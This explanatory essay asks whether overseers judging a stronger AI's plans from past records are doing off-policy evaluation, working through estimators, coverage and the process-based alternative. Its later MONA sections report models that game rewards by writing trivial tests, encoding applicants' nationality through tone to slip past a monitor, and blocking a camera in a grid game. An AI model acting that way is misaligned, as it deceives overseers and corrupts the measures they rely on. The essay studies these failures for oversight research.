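# Judging a Stronger AI's Plans from Past Outcomes: Is It Off-Policy Evaluation?

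## What an overseer must judge, and what evaluation from past records is

Some AI systems can plan better than the people who must approve their plans. The overseer (the person, team or weaker AI system that has to approve, reject or score a plan) may not be able to tell from reading such a system's plan whether it will work. Often the overseer can consult a record of earlier decisions and their results. Statisticians call a closely related task off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a new way of deciding would do from records made under a different one. It is less clear whether the overseer's task is the same, and whether another way of judging plans would work better.

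Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. It proposes experiments in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do and experts mark the work only at the end, so that mistakes are found before they cause harm outside the experiment. Nobody can do that marking once a system is ahead of every expert. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic treats the overseer's inability to obtain ground truth when the system is smarter as the central difficulty. Hubinger thought at the time that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing their work directly. *Comprehension Audits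 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a frontier AI lab using its protocols in production.

A good plan can look bad even to experts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the match in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who came to see it as brilliant only after the game had ended. An overseer who could veto moves would probably have vetoed this one. The result could vindicate the move because Go has an exact rule for who has won. When success is measured less exactly, a baffling plan with a high score may be a discovery or a bad plan that happened to score well, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which.

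### A firm, its records and an AI adviser

Suppose a firm has records of how 1,000 product launches turned out. It sold 900 of the products through shops (A) and 100 directly online (B). The firm now has an AI adviser that plans better than its managers do. The adviser recommends B for every launch, and later recommends C, a way of selling that nobody has tried. The managers cannot follow its reasons well enough to check them. What can they learn from the 1,000 results?

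A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is whatever the firm knows about the product and its market before choosing, and the action is the way of selling. The logging policy is the one that produced the record, in this case the managers' past practice, which sent nine launches in ten to the shops. The target policy is the one to be judged, in this case the adviser's, which gives B a probability of 1 for every product. A counterfactual outcome is the result that an action not taken would have had, such as the online sales of a product that went to the shops. On-policy data are results obtained by letting the target policy act, as the firm would do if it followed the adviser for its next fifty launches. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's average result from the logging policy's record, without using on-policy data.

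Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that other papers call the logging policy the "behavior policy" and the target policy the "evaluation policy". Their running example is a streaming service that keeps revising the system that picks the main recommendation on a user's home page. Before releasing a new version, the service uses old logs to estimate how that version would have performed. The on-policy alternative is a live test, usually an A/B test, in which some users get the new system and others get the old one. Firms use the logs because live tests cost money and can annoy customers. The objection to live tests is more serious in medicine. Tang and Wiens (2023) point out in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that testing a treatment policy live means clinicians follow its recommendations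 on real patients.

Off-policy evaluation aims at a single number, the value of the target policy. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, define it as the expected result over the situations that come up, the actions the policy takes in them, and the results those actions have. When there are only so many situations and actions to count, this becomes

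V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · r(x, a)

where π is the policy, p(x) is how often situation x comes up, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that situation, and r(x, a) is the average result of doing so. If many decisions come before the result, r gives way to the total over the whole sequence, but the idea stays the same.

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose half the firm's launches are new versions of products that customers already know, and half are wholly new products. Suppose online selling would succeed for 60% of the familiar products and 30% of the new ones. The value of "always B" is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45%. The firm doesn't know these success rates, but it can count successes among the 100 launches that did go online. That works if the managers picked those launches at random. If they favored familiar products, and 80 of the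 100 were familiar, the record will show about 54 successes (48 familiar, 6 new), and the firm will expect 54% from a policy whose value is 45%. Statisticians have estimators that correct for this kind of skew, provided the record contains enough of the right cases.

The value is also an average of how well the adviser's rule would do across launches like the old ones, so a rule with a high value can still fail on the launch the managers are considering.

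### Why a record is not an answer key

It would be easy to judge the adviser if the firm had an answer key, a list of what each of the 1,000 products would have earned under A, under B and under C. The managers could then look up the adviser's choice for each product and add up the results. What they have is much thinner:

| Launches in the record | Result under A | Result under B | Result under C |
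|---|---|---|---|
| 900 sold through shops | known | unknown | unknown |
| 100 sold directly online | unknown | known | unknown |

A full key would have 3,000 entries, and the record contains 1,000 of them. To mark "always B", the managers need all 1,000 results under B, but they have only 100. They have no results under C.

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) draws the same contrast in general terms. In ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with the right answers attached, the test data include the correct labels for each news article, say. Those labels can be used to score any program, even one written years later. A log of past decisions holds feedback only on what the old system chose. The paper calls such a log "both biased and incomplete" because it has too many of the choices the old system made most often and no feedback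 on the ones it didn't make. Gathering more of these records does not supply a full set of correct answers. Another 9,000 launches under the old managers would bring roughly 900 more results for B and still none for C.

Dudík and colleagues give everyday examples. A website learns whether a visitor clicked on the ad it showed, but nothing about the ads it didn't show. A doctor sees only how a patient fared on the treatment given. The results of the other choices can never be observed, because nobody can rerun the same visit or the same illness.

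Courts are a much closer match to the firm and its adviser, because an algorithm there makes recommendations to people who have been deciding without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail, and an algorithm scores the person's risk and recommends one or the other. In 943 of the hearings the judge did not see the recommendation, and the judge's decision differed from it in 30% of them. In 89 of these cases the judge demanded cash where the algorithm would have accepted a signature. Nobody can know whether those 89 people would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble if released on a signature, because the judge's decision removed the chance to find out. This problem is usually called *selective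 labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) stresses how common it is outside the courts too, because earlier decisions hide many of the outcomes that a new tool is meant to predict.

Ben-Michael and colleagues could learn more than a bare record would have allowed, because chance determined which hearings came with a recommendation. They could fairly compare the judge's decisions with and without the algorithm's help, and the help made no significant difference to accuracy. The algorithm never decided a case alone, so they could only work out a range for how its performance would compare with the judge's. That range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone tended to do worse, largely because it would have demanded cash from more people who would have committed no crime if released. So a partial record can sometimes show which of two policies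 is better even when it can't show exactly how well a policy would perform.

### Three things that go by the name of judging by outcomes

An overseer who claims to judge a system "by outcomes" could be doing any of three things, which differ in whose decisions produced the evidence.

*Scoring a plan after it has run.* The firm does what the adviser recommends, sells the next product online and sees what it earns. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains AI systems this way. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The results come from the adviser's own choices, so they are on-policy data, and averaging them requires no guess about a counterfactual. But they arrive too late for an overseer who has to decide whether to allow that launch.

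*Judging a proposed plan from other people's past decisions.* The managers with their 1,000 launches are in this position. The plan has not run, and the people who produced the record followed a different policy from the adviser's. Of the three cases, only this one is clearly off-policy by definition. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, frame the audit of an AI agent before deployment in the same way, with logs from an older version of the system or from human operators. They contrast this with the standard approach of deploying the agent and observing what happens, which for a self-driving car means long and costly road tests. Their experiments use simulated tasks and driving logs, which are quite different from a written business plan. But they face exactly the problem the firm has with C. Without further assumptions, the logs cannot be used to value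 an action that the new policy would take but the old one never took. They therefore add a limited number of trials that target these gaps.

Whether a system's track record counts as on-policy evidence depends on how much has changed since the system earned it. Suppose the adviser has already run fifty launches and forty went well. If it is the same adviser and the products are of the same sort, those fifty results are on-policy data, and their plain average is enough to estimate its success rate. If the firm has since installed a new version, the record belongs to a different policy, even if the two versions have similar names. The record can also mislead if the adviser has moved into markets where it never worked before, because the situations have changed even though the policy has not.

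### Outcomes, reasons and trials

Outcome-based oversight judges a system by the results of its actions. How the system chose those actions plays no part in the judgement.

In process-based oversight, an overseer judges a system by the steps and reasons that lead to its actions. The overseer can do this before any result exists, and even when there will never be one.

The terms "outcome-based" and "process-based" owe much to *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning. The essay gives the example of an AI that advises on business decisions such as product launches. The outcome-based version trains on business returns and learns whatever looks good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has checked them thoroughly with AI tools. In a mixed version, people first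 use their own judgement to narrow the options to a few that look about equally good, and a black-box predictor of long-term returns then picks among them. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

"Process" can also mean something broader. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating whatever produced it, including the AI system itself and how its developers made it. A track record is evidence about process in this sense, even though it consists entirely of outcomes. Ought uses the word more narrowly, to mean the reasoning behind a particular action.

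There are three main answers to the managers' question. The first is that an overseer who judges a stronger system's plans from past outcomes is doing off-policy evaluation, and should use its methods and respect its limits. No single paper appears to state this whole view, so it is reconstructed here, with the statistics coming from work such as that of Dudík and colleagues and the closest application to AI oversight from Li and colleagues. A second, rival answer is that the overseer should judge the reasoning and approve a plan only if it makes sense before anyone has seen a result. The third, also a rival to the first, is that the overseer should try the plan on a small scale or check its result directly, replacing the estimate with an observation.

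## The case that judging plans from past outcomes is off-policy evaluation

The argument that an overseer who judges plans from past outcomes is doing off-policy evaluation rests on matching the parts of the two tasks:

| The overseer's task | Off-policy evaluation | Where the match comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What the managers knew about each product | Situation | Published work |
| The managers' past choices | Logging policy | Published work, often with doctors or older software in the managers' place |
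| The adviser's choices | Target policy | Published work, including some on language models |
| How each launch turned out | Reward | Published work |
| Approving or refusing the adviser | Comparing its estimated value with a threshold | Published as a rule for software, reconstructed here for a human overseer |
| Being unable to follow the adviser's reasons | No counterpart | Reconstruction |

In medicine, people already serve as the logging policy. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) treats clinicians' past decisions as that policy and an algorithm's treatment rule as the target policy. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), both policies are language models.

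Approving a plan also has a counterpart in published work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), the user sets a minimum performance and a confidence level, and a policy counts as safe if the data show, at that confidence level, that it meets the minimum. The paper adds that "safe" here describes what we believe about a policy given the data, not a property of the policy itself. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), a new policy replaces the current one only if the lower confidence bound on the improvement (roughly, the smallest gain that the data make plausible) is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, this rule kept the rate of wrong adoptions at or below 5%.

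The link to oversight is the reconstructed part of this case, since Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight without referring to past records. But a policy's value depends on what the policy does in each situation, not on why, so the managers can calculate that value without understanding the adviser's recommendations. All they need from the adviser is its choice for each of the 1,000 old products, which they can get by giving it the old briefs. They should make sure it hasn't already learned from the results of the old launches, because it would then look better on those launches than on new ones.

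A defender of the view can also argue that informal judgements are off-policy evaluation. A manager who thinks "online launches have gone well, so the adviser is probably right" has guessed the value of one policy from decisions made under another, without doing any statistics. If so, the limits of off-policy evaluation apply to these judgements too.

### Importance sampling for a single decision

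A plain average of the record gives the value of the managers' own policy, π₀, because π₀ determined how often each action appears. To get the value of the adviser's policy, π, start from the definition and multiply and divide each term by π₀(a | x):

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · r(x, a)

The total is the same as before. But it is now an average over situations and actions as they occur in the record, with each result multiplied by the ratio in square brackets. This ratio is the importance weight, w. Averaging over the n decisions in the record gives the importance-sampling estimator:

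V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

Suppose 540 of the 900 shop launches succeeded (60%) and 70 of the 100 online launches did (70%), and that the managers sent one product in ten online regardless of what it was. The policy "always B" gives each shop launch a weight of 0/0.9 = 0 and each online launch a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimated success rate is 70 × 10 / 1,000 = 70%. The managers' policy succeeded 61% of the time, so the adviser looks nine percentage points better.

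In this case the weights only reproduce the success rate of the online launches. They matter more when the managers' choices depended on the product. In the skewed record from earlier, 80 of the 100 online launches were familiar products, and the raw success rate was 54%, although the true value of "always B" was 45%. If the firm launched 500 products of each kind, a familiar product had a 16% chance of going online and a new one had a 4% chance, so the weights are 6.25 and 25. With 48 successes among the familiar products and 6 among the new ones, the estimate is (48 × 6.25 + 6 × 25) / 1,000 = 0.45, the true value.

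Weighting has a price, and the effective sample size measures it:

nₑ = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) explains the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples that a record made under another policy can supply. For "always B" in the unskewed record, it is 1,000² / (100 × 10²), or 100. The firm has 1,000 results but knows roughly as much as if it had followed the adviser 100 times. In the skewed record, it is only 64, because the 20 new products carry half of the total weight.

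The plain estimate also depends on how many products chance sends online. If 110 had gone online, with 77 successes, the success rate would still be 70% but the estimate would be 0.77. The self-normalised estimator corrects this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. With 100 effective cases, its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. The estimated gain of nine points then has a lower bound of about two points at 95% confidence and about minus one point at 99%. A firm using the published approval rule would accept the adviser at 95% confidence but refuse it at 99%.

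### Outcome models and the doubly robust estimator

The managers could instead fit an outcome model, r̂(x, a), which predicts the result of each way of selling for each kind of product. They would then average its predictions for the adviser's choices:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a)

This method needs no weights, so a few unusual launches cannot swing the estimate, but it can be biased. Dudík and colleagues point out that people usually fit such a model without knowing which policy they will use it to judge, so it may be accurate mainly for actions the new policy seldom takes. A model fitted to the firm's data could have this problem, because nine-tenths of the data concern shops, which the adviser never uses.

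The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model made on the actual record:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Suppose the managers apply this method to the skewed record, using a poor model that ignores the kind of product and predicts a 54% chance of success for every online launch. The model predicts 43.2 successes among the 80 familiar products, and there were 48. It predicts 10.8 among the 20 new ones, and there were 6. With the correct weights, the corrections are 4.8 × 6.25 = 30 and −4.8 × 25 = −120. They sum to −90, or −0.09 per launch, which lowers the model's prediction from 0.54 to 0.45.

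The managers might also have the weights wrong, by assuming that every product had a one-in-ten chance of going online. The three estimators then give these values for a policy whose true value is 45%:

| Estimator | Both inputs right | Only the weights wrong | Only the model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 45% | 54% | 45% | 54% |
| Outcome model | 45% | 45% | 54% | 54% |
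| Doubly robust | 45% | 45% | 45% | 54% |

The name "doubly robust" comes from the two middle columns. Dudík and colleagues note that both inputs are often somewhat wrong in practice. The two errors then multiply, so the bias stays small if either error is small.

The doubly robust estimator also tends to vary less than importance sampling, because large weights multiply only the model's errors, not the whole result. This can change which policies an overseer approves. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested both estimators in the simulated Mountain Car task, using a rule that approved policies based on lower confidence bounds. The candidate policies were mostly good, but the rule gained much less from them when it used importance sampling, mainly because the wide margins of error led it to reject policies that differed too much from the old one.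 An overseer of a stronger system could also reject good plans this way, since the system's best plans may well be the ones least like past practice.

### What has to be true of the record

Coverage means that, in each situation, every action the target policy might take had some chance of being taken when the record was made. If the managers had launched only familiar products online, their 100 online launches would provide coverage for familiar products but not for new ones. Douglas and colleagues distinguish weak overlap, which covers the actions of one particular target policy, from strong overlap, which covers every possible action and so allows the same record to be used to judge any policy. The firm's record covers the actions of "always B", but not every action the adviser might propose.

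The overseer also needs the logging policy's probabilities to compute the importance weights. Software can store them as it makes each choice. Managers don't randomize their choices, so the firm has to estimate the probabilities from how often similar products went online. Software logs can also lack them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reconstructs the missing probabilities for a language-model health coach already in use and warns that this can bias the estimates.

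The past choices must also have had no unrecorded reason that affected the results, which is harder to check. Suppose the managers sold a product online when its maker already had a large following there, and nobody wrote this down. The 70% success rate would then apply to products with a following, and a longer record of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes this problem in usage logs of language models. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly, so differences in the logged ratings partly reflect differences between readers. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, each model's value can be recovered from a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, combined with a simulator that reruns the models on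 stored prompts. The usage log only makes the estimate more precise, however large it is.

The record must also measure the right result accurately, since weighting cannot fix a sales figure that includes returned goods. The result of each decision must also depend only on the action taken in that case, a condition Douglas and colleagues call consistency. This condition could easily fail for the firm, because online launches may have competed little with one another when they were a tenth of all launches, but a thousand of them might compete for the same buyers.

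### Plans that are missing or rare in the record

Under "always C", every launch in the record has a weight of zero, because the adviser would not have sold any of those products through shops or directly online. The importance-sampling estimate is therefore zero. The terms for C dropped out of the sum because the derivation divided by π₀(a | x), which is zero for C. Douglas and colleagues note that such an estimate has no variance. It would be zero in every record the old managers could have produced, and a careless reader could mistake that for precision.

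Whether zero is a cautious guess about an untried plan depends on how the firm scores outcomes. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes importance sampling as "inherently imputing reward 0" to untried actions. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, C looks certain to fail. If a success counts as 0 and a failure as −1, the same launches give A a value of −0.4, B −0.3 and C 0, so C looks certain to succeed. When Sachdeva and colleagues trained image classifiers on logs with missing actions, plain importance sampling performed much worse with rewards on the second scale than on the first. A system that learns to maximise such an estimate can end up choosing untried actions because there is no evidence about them.

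A plan is often only partly new. Suppose the adviser recommends C for 300 of the 1,000 products and B for the rest, with no pattern to which products get which. About 70 of the online launches keep their weight of 10, and if 49 of them succeeded, the estimate is 0.49. The true value is 0.49 plus 0.3 times the success rate of C, so it lies between 0.49 and 0.79. If the managers' own policy succeeds 61% of the time, we can't tell from the record whether the adviser would do better or worse.

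An outcome model that describes each way of selling by features such as price and delivery time can produce an estimate for C, but only by extrapolating from A and B. The doubly robust estimator returns the same estimate, because its correction terms all have a weight of zero. Sachdeva and colleagues found that this approach did well on both of their datasets when the model was good, and got worse as they removed information from the model. They stress that where the record has no data, these methods have no safeguard against a wrong model.

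A better estimator would not solve this. Suppose C would succeed 90% of the time in one world and 10% in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. The 1,000 launches under the old managers would look the same in both, so no method using only those launches could tell the worlds apart. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang et al., 2024) makes the same point about a hospital that has never prescribed a new drug, and studies how to add experts' predictions of the missing results.

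AlphaGo's 37th move is a different case, because a human could have played it. In March 2016 Google put the chance of a human doing so at 1 in 10,000. If AlphaGo was certain to play the move, the move's importance weight is 10,000. Suppose an overseer had 1,000 records of human players in that position. The chance that none played the move is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%, and the estimate would then be zero. If one player had made the move and won, the estimated probability of winning would be 10,000 / 1,000, or 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Coverage holds, so the estimator is right on average over many such sets of records, but the estimate from nearly any single set is useless. The overseer would need about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing the move at least once.

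Google's figure is an estimate from a neural network that AlphaGo's developers trained to predict the moves of human experts. It is not a count of what people did in that position, since a position that far into a game has probably never come up twice. Errors in such small probabilities can change the weights a lot. If the true chance were 1 in 2,000, the weight would be 2,000 instead of 10,000. Google also gave odds of 1 in 10,000 for a move that a human did play, Lee Sedol's 78th in the fourth game.

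### What the overseer gains from the match

The managers hardly need statistics to see that they know little about C. Off-policy evaluation identifies exactly what they are missing, which is the average result of C for each kind of product. They can then ask whoever vouches for the adviser for evidence about that average, which a long list of good results from shops would not provide.

It also separates having too little data from having the wrong kind. Ten times as many launches under the old managers would cut the standard error for "always B" from about 4.6 points to about 1.4, but would leave C as uncertain as before. The kind of data can matter a lot even when coverage is complete. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that used only the best ten. A log of 1,000 observations concentrated on ten promising recommendations gave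 as accurate an estimate as an evenly spread log of 100,000.

An overseer can check for some of the warning signs before anyone approves the plan. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so the overseer can calculate it without running the new policy or looking at the past results. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking that it is close to the full size of the record and that the average weight is close to 1. Sachdeva and colleagues explain the second check with a theorem that the expected average weight and the share of the target policy's choices that the record doesn't cover always add up to 1. For "always B" the average weight is 1. For the adviser that recommends C for three products in ten it is 0.7, so the record doesn't cover 30% of that adviser's choices. An overseer could set a limit on this share, much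 as Sachdeva and colleagues did when training new policies.

These checks can give alarming results. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from the records of 44,894 stroke patients. But a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because the checks cannot detect unrecorded reasons or wrong probabilities. In the skewed launch record, managers who wrongly gave every online launch a weight of 10 would calculate an effective sample size of 100, when the correct weights give 64. The average weight would be 1 in both cases, so the mistaken analysis would do better on the checks than the correct one.

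### Language models judged from feedback on other models

Researchers have already applied off-policy evaluation to language models. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could use people's feedback on one model's responses to estimate how well another model would do, without a new study. In their set-up, a model gives a short ranked list of responses to a prompt, and a person ranks the same responses by preference. The model scores 1 if its first choice is also the person's and 0 otherwise, so its value is the probability that their first choices match.

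They tested this on 500 prompts, each with seven responses written by popular language models. The logging policy was the model Phi3, and the target policy shifted gradually from Phi3 to another model, Llama3. Plain importance sampling had the largest errors at every list length. For lists of more than two responses, the best method weighted the set of responses on the list and ignored their order. This works because a person's ranking of a set shows which response they would prefer, whatever order a model put them in. If the person ranks all seven, every weight becomes 1, and the ranking can be used to score any policy that chooses among those responses to that prompt. The restriction to seven fixed responses made the test much easier than ordinary use, where a new model can write something that the old one never would.

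Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, addressed the harder case, in which people have rated an older model's responses but not a newer one's. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words or parts of words, so over a long response, small differences between the two models build up until nearly every weight is close to zero. Their method compares responses by meaning rather than by probability. It takes scores from AI judges and corrects them with the human ratings, giving more weight to rated responses that resemble the newer model's.

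In a test on public votes between chatbots, importance sampling missed GPT-4's actual win rate by an average of 41 percentage points. The doubly robust estimator missed by 9 or 13 points, depending on how it combined the judges' scores, and the new method by 5 or 3. The 41-point error doesn't show importance sampling at its best, because the models' own probabilities were unavailable and Xiang and colleagues had to estimate the weights. The new method has its own coverage condition, which is that the older model must have produced responses close in meaning to the newer model's. The method judges single responses and does not yet handle sequences of actions. For sequences, *The Replay Gap* (2026) warns that multiplying weights over 50 steps leaves almost no effective sample.

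People in both studies could say whether they preferred a response as soon as they had read it, whereas the firm has to wait for sales before it can rate a launch.

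## The case for judging the reasoning instead of the outcomes

Suppose two advisers both recommend C for every launch. One has worked out that C would reach customers who live far from any shop, and the other has misread a column of the sales data. Off-policy evaluation gives them the same value because it uses only their choices. But only the first adviser's explanation gives the managers some reason to think C will work, so managers who can read the explanations have information they couldn't get from the 1,000 launches.

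This only helps if they can follow the explanation, and the managers in the example cannot. So the view that an overseer should judge the reasoning is partly a view about which plans to allow, because it implies that the firm should use an adviser that proposes only plans it can explain to the managers.

### Ought's two reasons

Ought gives two reasons for supervising how a system works instead of what it achieves. One is that results are often unavailable. The long-term effects of a vaccine or a government policy can take decades to appear, while anyone can quickly find out whether a short conversation persuaded somebody. If AI systems can learn only from results, they will get good at persuasion long before they get good at long-range planning.

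The other reason is that a system can game an outcome measure, because such measures do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. Ought expects a capable enough system to eventually raise its scores by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the work.

Ought's two versions of a business adviser would differ in this way. Suppose the firm scores launches by their first three months of sales. An adviser that learns from those scores may learn that deep early discounts score well, even if they only bring forward sales that would have come later. An adviser that learns from a supervisor's foresight gets no credit for the discounts unless the supervisor expects them to help the firm.

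People already trust some plans because of the reasoning behind them. Ought writes that engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules. They did not need a record of very similar telescopes. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from traces of the earth's past magnetic field in the surrounding sediment, although nobody can go back and check the answer.

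Engineers come to understand a telescope's modules partly by testing them, so even that example relies on results, though they are results for the parts. Ought says the "fundamental problem" of building a process-based system is splitting a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Its example is a review of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer defines the question, searches for studies, checks each one for relevance, design and bias, discards those that fail and summarises the rest. An overseer can check each step without knowing whether iron helps.

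### How reasons can make up for missing records

Splitting a plan into steps can also restore coverage. A small calculation illustrates this argument, though Ought does not make it in statistical terms.

Suppose the adviser proposes a launch with a lower price, free returns and a spring date. The firm has used each of these in 20% of its 1,000 launches, independently of the other two. About 200 launches therefore provide evidence about each step, but only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 8 combine all three. An overseer who treats the plan as a single action can use only those eight results. If about half of all launches succeed, the standard error of the plan's success rate is about 18 percentage points.

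An overseer who estimates each step's effect separately and adds them up can use all 1,000 launches, which lowers the standard error to about 6 points. The gain is larger for longer plans. With ten such steps, almost certainly no launch in the record would have combined them all, so there would be no usable evidence on the plan as a whole. Each step would still appear in about 200 launches, and the standard error of the combined estimate would be about 10 points.

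All this assumes that the steps do not change one another's effects. A lower price and free returns might each be profitable alone, but a product with both could lose money on every sale. Adding up the separate effects would then give the wrong answer, however many launches the firm had. The firm can check this only weakly against its record, because about 40 launches combine any given pair of steps and eight combine all three.

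If the adviser explains that the lower price wins customers by giving up margin, and that free returns also reduce margin, the managers can see the conflict without any data. Adding up separate effects is a kind of outcome model, so a statistician doing off-policy evaluation could use it too. The statistician would still need evidence that the effects add up, and eight launches provide little. If a step has never been tried, as with C, the managers have to split it further or rely on knowledge from outside the firm.

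### MONA: rewarding foresight in training

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the preference for foresight into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward through an undesired strategy whose steps increase the reward only in combination.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later rewards. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

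π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) ]

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A system that learns this way can still carry out long plans, but it has an incentive to learn them only to the extent that the overseer can see why each step would be useful.

The approval must not depend on the action's outcome. Suppose the adviser first chooses how the firm will measure success and then runs the launch. If the managers wait for the results and use them to reward the choice of measure, the adviser gains by choosing a lenient one. If they judge the choice before there are any results, the adviser gains from a lenient measure only if it looks like a good idea to them. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a causal diagram. Under MONA,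 a system choosing an action has an incentive to influence the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it also has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward.

The rule excludes only the consequences of the system's own action. The managers can still study the 1,000 old launches before they approve a plan, because the adviser had no influence on those launches.

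### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks they designed to make reward hacking possible and easy to see.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the other model but did better on the held-back tests.

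The second task concerned loan applications. The model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.4, and MONA scored roughly that. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above it while hardly ever triggering the monitor, because the model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same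 figures left "very little disposable income". Switching the nationalities greatly reduced the score of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but did not change the MONA model's score.

The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject of nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide nationality. In one run, they reversed the penalty by mistake and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through tone.

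The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees this happen, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and collect two rewards. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the fully short-sighted MONA agent did not. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. Even when the errors were large, the agent did the job well at some planning length without blocking the camera. In practice, an overseer would not know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to choose the planning length cautiously.

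Both methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether rewards from later steps also counted toward earlier ones. The results don't show that feedback on each step is enough to prevent cheating, because the models that cheated had received that feedback too. MONA also still used outcomes. It rewarded the programming model for passing tests and the loan model for correct decisions, but gave the earlier step no credit for either. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so the evidence on longer plans comes from the grid game.

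### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the score of that decision as the approval for the summary. The cheating came back, even though the model in training had nothing to gain from its own later decision. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to decide by nationality.

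"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" describes a range of ways to produce approval, which it expects to become less safe as approval depends more on results. At the safe end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. The paper expects that the overseer will often do better by predicting how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what the system does next. The overseer could also rely on a better predictor, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and bet on it, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the cheating. At the unsafe end, the overseer lets the whole plan run and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary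 reinforcement learning.

So predicting sales more accurately does not always improve the firm's oversight. If a forecaster knows that the adviser's launches score well but doesn't know why, the forecasts will repeat any flaw in the score.

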